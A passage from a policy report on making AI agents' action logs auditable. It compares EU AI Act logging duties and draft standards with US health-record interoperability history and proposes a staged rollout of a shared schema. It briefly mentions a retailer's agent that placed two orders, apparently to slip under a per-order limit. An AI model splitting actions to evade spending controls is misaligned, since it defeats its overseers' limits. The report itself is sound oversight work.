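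It did much less for exchange between organizations, although HITECH tied meaningful use to the ability to exchange data, as Tiwari and colleagues note. For *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians*, Everson, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 8,122 doctors between November 2023 and October 2024. The doctors had to answer to keep their board certification, so those who were busy or uninterested could not skip the survey. Each column below counts only doctors who also met the conditions in the columns to its left.

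| Information from outside organizations | Often arrives automatically | Often easy to find | Often easy to use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medications | 32% | 21% | 13% |
| Test results from hospitals | 19% | 11% | 8% |
| Records of visits | 32% | 22% | 19% |

The most common answer to most questions was "sometimes", so data does move, but doctors can't count on it. Epic users had 60% higher odds of a good experience with medication data than athenahealth users, while Allscripts users had 77% lower odds than athenahealth users.

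Everson and colleagues then simulated a 20-percentage-point rise in the share of doctors who often received medication data automatically. If nothing else changed, the share with a good experience at every step would rise by only about one point. If the newly connected doctors did as well at the later steps as those already connected, it would rise by about eight points (20 × 0.67 × 0.62).

Auditors would lose usable agent logs at each step, from recording to delivery. If 80% of deployers record refusals, 80% of those use the shared field names, and 80% of those can supply the log before an investigation ends, an auditor would get a usable record from about half of all deployers (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%).

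### Certification, interfaces and penalties

Certification gave hospitals a list of products that had passed the same tests, and the payments gave vendors a strong reason to get on it. But the certified products that D'Amore and colleagues examined still produced documents that other systems could not reliably read. The program's second stage required a hospital to provide a summary for more than half of the patients it passed on to other care, and to send more than 10% of summaries electronically. A hospital could meet these targets even if the next doctor could not open the file.

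The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 instead required certified vendors to offer interfaces that outside software could use "without special effort". To implement this, ONC's 2020 rule required vendors to support FHIR by the end of 2022. App developers could then write for one kind of interface instead of negotiating a format with each vendor. The survey took place after that deadline, but it asked about exchange between medical organizations, so it provides little evidence of how well the rule worked for apps.

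The same Act allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation for vendors that block information, but the inspector general could not begin enforcing them until September 2023. A vendor deciding in 2018 whether to block a competitor therefore had little reason to fear a fine. Two years after enforcement became possible, the health department was still announcing a crackdown.

The clinical experience suggests that targets for agent logs should measure what an auditor can do with the record. A target such as "90% of agents keep logs" would be easy to meet and would repeat the mistake of counting documents sent. Large subsidies also seem unnecessary, because companies that deploy agents often already pay for monitoring, whereas many hospitals in 2008 had no electronic record at all. Most of the remaining work is connecting that monitoring to approvals and delegated authority.

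### What the AI Act requires

The EU relies on legal duties instead of payments. Under the adopted text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider (roughly, the vendor) and the deployer monitor the system. The article lists minimum contents for only one type of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

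Article 19, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both apply only to logs the company itself controls. A vendor that stores nothing under a zero-retention contract has no logs to keep, and neither article requires the deployer's tool suppliers or trading partners to keep theirs.

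Some guides to these articles contain errors that a schema designer might copy. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance guide, presents the biometric list as a minimum for all high-risk systems. An anonymous website, agentliability-eu.pages.dev, says that systems must be "designed and developed with capabilities" for recording. That wording comes from the Commission's 2021 proposal, and the adopted text dropped it. The site also cites Article 26(5) instead of 26(6) for the deployer's retention period.

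Older guides also give the wrong dates, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed all three articles. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in hiring, education and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

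A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the law firm Cooley, the exemption works by type and model, so a vendor can keep selling new units of an old design. This gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor. Many agents will probably lose the exemption because they change so often, but an auditor may first have to argue about whether an update was significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Cooley's table gives that date for all such systems, but the provision is in an article about systems already on the market.

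The Regulation gives late standards as one reason for the delay. Legislators had set a date for the duty and relied on committees to explain how to meet it, but the committees fell behind.

### What the two logging standards settle

Two standards are meant to fill in the details of Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, provides the technical groundwork, and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and maps it to the AI Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

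The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, published in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists events that should trigger a log entry, including errors, the outcomes of users' requests and human intervention. It also covers storage and access by third parties. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German engineering association, adds that logs must capture failed operations and retry attempts. This requirement could cover the retailer's refused order if the ordering tool reports the refusal as an error.

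Neither standard requires a common record format. The first draft includes an information model only as an example in an annex, and the draft lets log entries be anything from structured data to screenshots. VDE notes that the logging component "does not impose a fixed schema". Two vendors could both follow the same standard and give an auditor logs that share no field names.

The European draft, in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, has the provider choose, based on risk, which events to log. It counts damage to property as harm only if the damage can injure people, make them ill or interfere with their fundamental rights. An unwanted $15,000 purchase probably would not qualify. The draft also defines traceability as being able to verify that a system worked as sold and within its intended purpose. The retailer's agent could pass that test even though it placed two orders, because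 placing orders is its intended purpose.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. This supports adding approvals and delegation chains to the logs, although a court might decide that the article requires less.

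The ISO draft requires a system's technical documentation to specify the log data structures it uses. A vendor could meet this requirement by naming a shared schema and its version, which would connect the schema to the AI Act without any change to the law. Even a vendor that kept its own format would have to describe it, and an auditor could use the description to build a translator.

Neither standard was final in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, and the European draft had just opened for public comment, more than 15 months after that stage was due. CEN-CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible, plans to publish the European standard on May 30, 2027. The EU must then cite it before vendors can rely on it to show compliance. The first AI Act standard, on quality management, was approved in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI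 Act*, and the EU cited it in October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. If citing the logging standard also takes four months, vendors will have about two months to use it before the first deadline.

### American measures

US measures mostly apply to developers of the most capable models and focus on incidents and audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Neither law prescribes fields for an agent's action log, but searchable logs make a short deadline easier to meet. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI investigated for six days, twice as long as New York will allow for a report, and could not reconstruct the times of its agents' actions.

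Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards would be a good place to require records of refusals and approvals. However, the accord is voluntary, and none of these measures cover a retailer that deploys another company's agent.

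In a February 2026 concept paper on agent identity, the cybersecurity center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked how agents could log their actions verifiably and how to tie those actions to a person's authorization. Answers would help fill two of the empty rows in the comparison of formats, the ones for the principal and for delegation.

### Comparing the levers

| Lever | Who pays first | How soon it could work | Risk of freezing a poor schema |
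| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal mandate | Vendors and deployers | Several years | High, if the law names one version |
| Procurement terms | The vendor, which may raise its price | At the next contract | Low for the market, but buyers may ask for different things |
| Insurance | The deployer, in return for a lower premium | Once insurers can price the risk | Moderate, if insurers copy one another's forms |
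| Voluntary adoption | Vendors that expect to gain | Quickly for debugging fields, perhaps never for approvals | Moderate, because old defaults persist |

Of these options, only a mandate reaches a deployer with something to hide, but it is slow. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first logging duties will arrive more than three years later. Speeding up the standards creates another risk. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), an AI standard can skip its final vote if the public consultation goes well, with any comments held over for the next version. This saves months, but the standard may be published with faults that people have already reported. CEN-CENELEC calls the measure exceptional and temporary. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more open about this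 work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Procurement is probably the best place to start. A bank or government department that buys agents can ask in its next contract for logs that record refusals, approvals and the principal. It can also require the vendor to pass public tests with default settings and supply records to an auditor within, say, five working days. If the terms turn out badly, the buyer can change them at renewal. Small deployers have less bargaining power, but they benefit if vendors build one product for everybody. The danger is that 20 large buyers will write 20 different lists, so they should all refer to the same core schema.

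Insurers also want a common format because they need to compare claims from many companies. The website agentliability-eu.pages.dev says that operators without complete logs risk having claims denied, but offers no evidence. Insurance could also discourage logging. Suppose a retailer pays a premium of $100,000 and would get 10% off for keeping full logs. If better logging costs $4,000 a year, the retailer gains $6,000. But if the retailer fears that the logs would let the insurer reject a $500,000 claim, an increase of just 1.2 percentage points in the chance of rejection would cancel that gain. Insurers would have to promise that an honest record of a mistake will not void the policy.

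Voluntary adoption requires the least work from regulators. It has already spread the logging of trace IDs and tool names, because developers use them to find faults. It has done little to spread records of approvals, which mainly help people outside the company. It also doesn't guarantee flexibility, as the old default field names in OpenTelemetry's Python libraries show.

These methods work best in sequence, starting with contracts and voluntary efforts to find the schema's faults before a law makes them harder to fix.

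### A rollout in four stages

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot, 6 months | Five deployers log agent purchases using the core fields | Outside auditors can decide at least five of the retailer's six rules at every deployer |
| Two implementations, 6 months | Two vendors that share no code build the schema into their products | The same questions get the same answers from both |
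| Public tests, 6 months | Any vendor can enter, and organizers publish the results under default settings | Several products pass, including one that small deployers can afford |
| Requirement | Regulators or large buyers require conforming records | Regular review, with new tests after incidents |

The pilot should cover only purchases, as Clement McDonald's clinical standard began with only laboratory results. It should include at least one purchase between companies, because a schema that works inside one retailer may fail when its supplier has to match the records. The deployers should also count the hours spent connecting each field. If approvals take 30 hours and delegation chains take 600, the schema's maintainers may need to simplify delegation chains before asking everyone to log them.

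Public money would be most useful in these early stages. It could pay for the auditors' time, the mock ordering systems and an open-source recorder, all of which many companies would use but few would pay for alone. The results should include failures, since a vendor that passes only after its engineers change 40 settings hasn't made a product an ordinary deployer can use.

In the last stage, the law should describe what an auditor must be able to find out, such as which orders the system refused and who approved the others. A regulator can then keep a separate list of schema versions that meet this requirement. ONC's Standards Version Advancement Process similarly lets certified vendors move to approved newer versions of a standard before the regulation changes. The regulator could accept both the current version and the previous one, so that vendors have time to update without supporting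 every old format.

The requirement should start with agents that can spend large amounts. The threshold should apply to an agent's total spending over a year, because a per-order threshold would encourage deployers to do what the retailer's agent did. For the first year, "not recorded" could remain a valid entry for approvals if the deployer publishes how often it appears. After that, a missing approval on a covered purchase would count as a breach.

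A pilot starting in January 2027 would reach the last stage in July 2028, after the AI Act's first deadline and a month before its second. In the meantime, vendors of high-risk systems could use the pilot version and cite it in their technical documentation.

The main objection to this order is that every condition gives vendors another chance to stall. They could send junior staff to the pilot, then say that the schema needs more study. The AI Act's postponement shows that the worry is realistic, even if nobody delayed its standards on purpose. The regulator should therefore set the final date at the start and publish a simple fallback. If no schema has passed the tests by then, deployers would have to give auditors their original logs, a description of every field and a list of the events they do not record. Vendors that preferred a common format to answering those requests one by one would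 have a reason to finish the schema.
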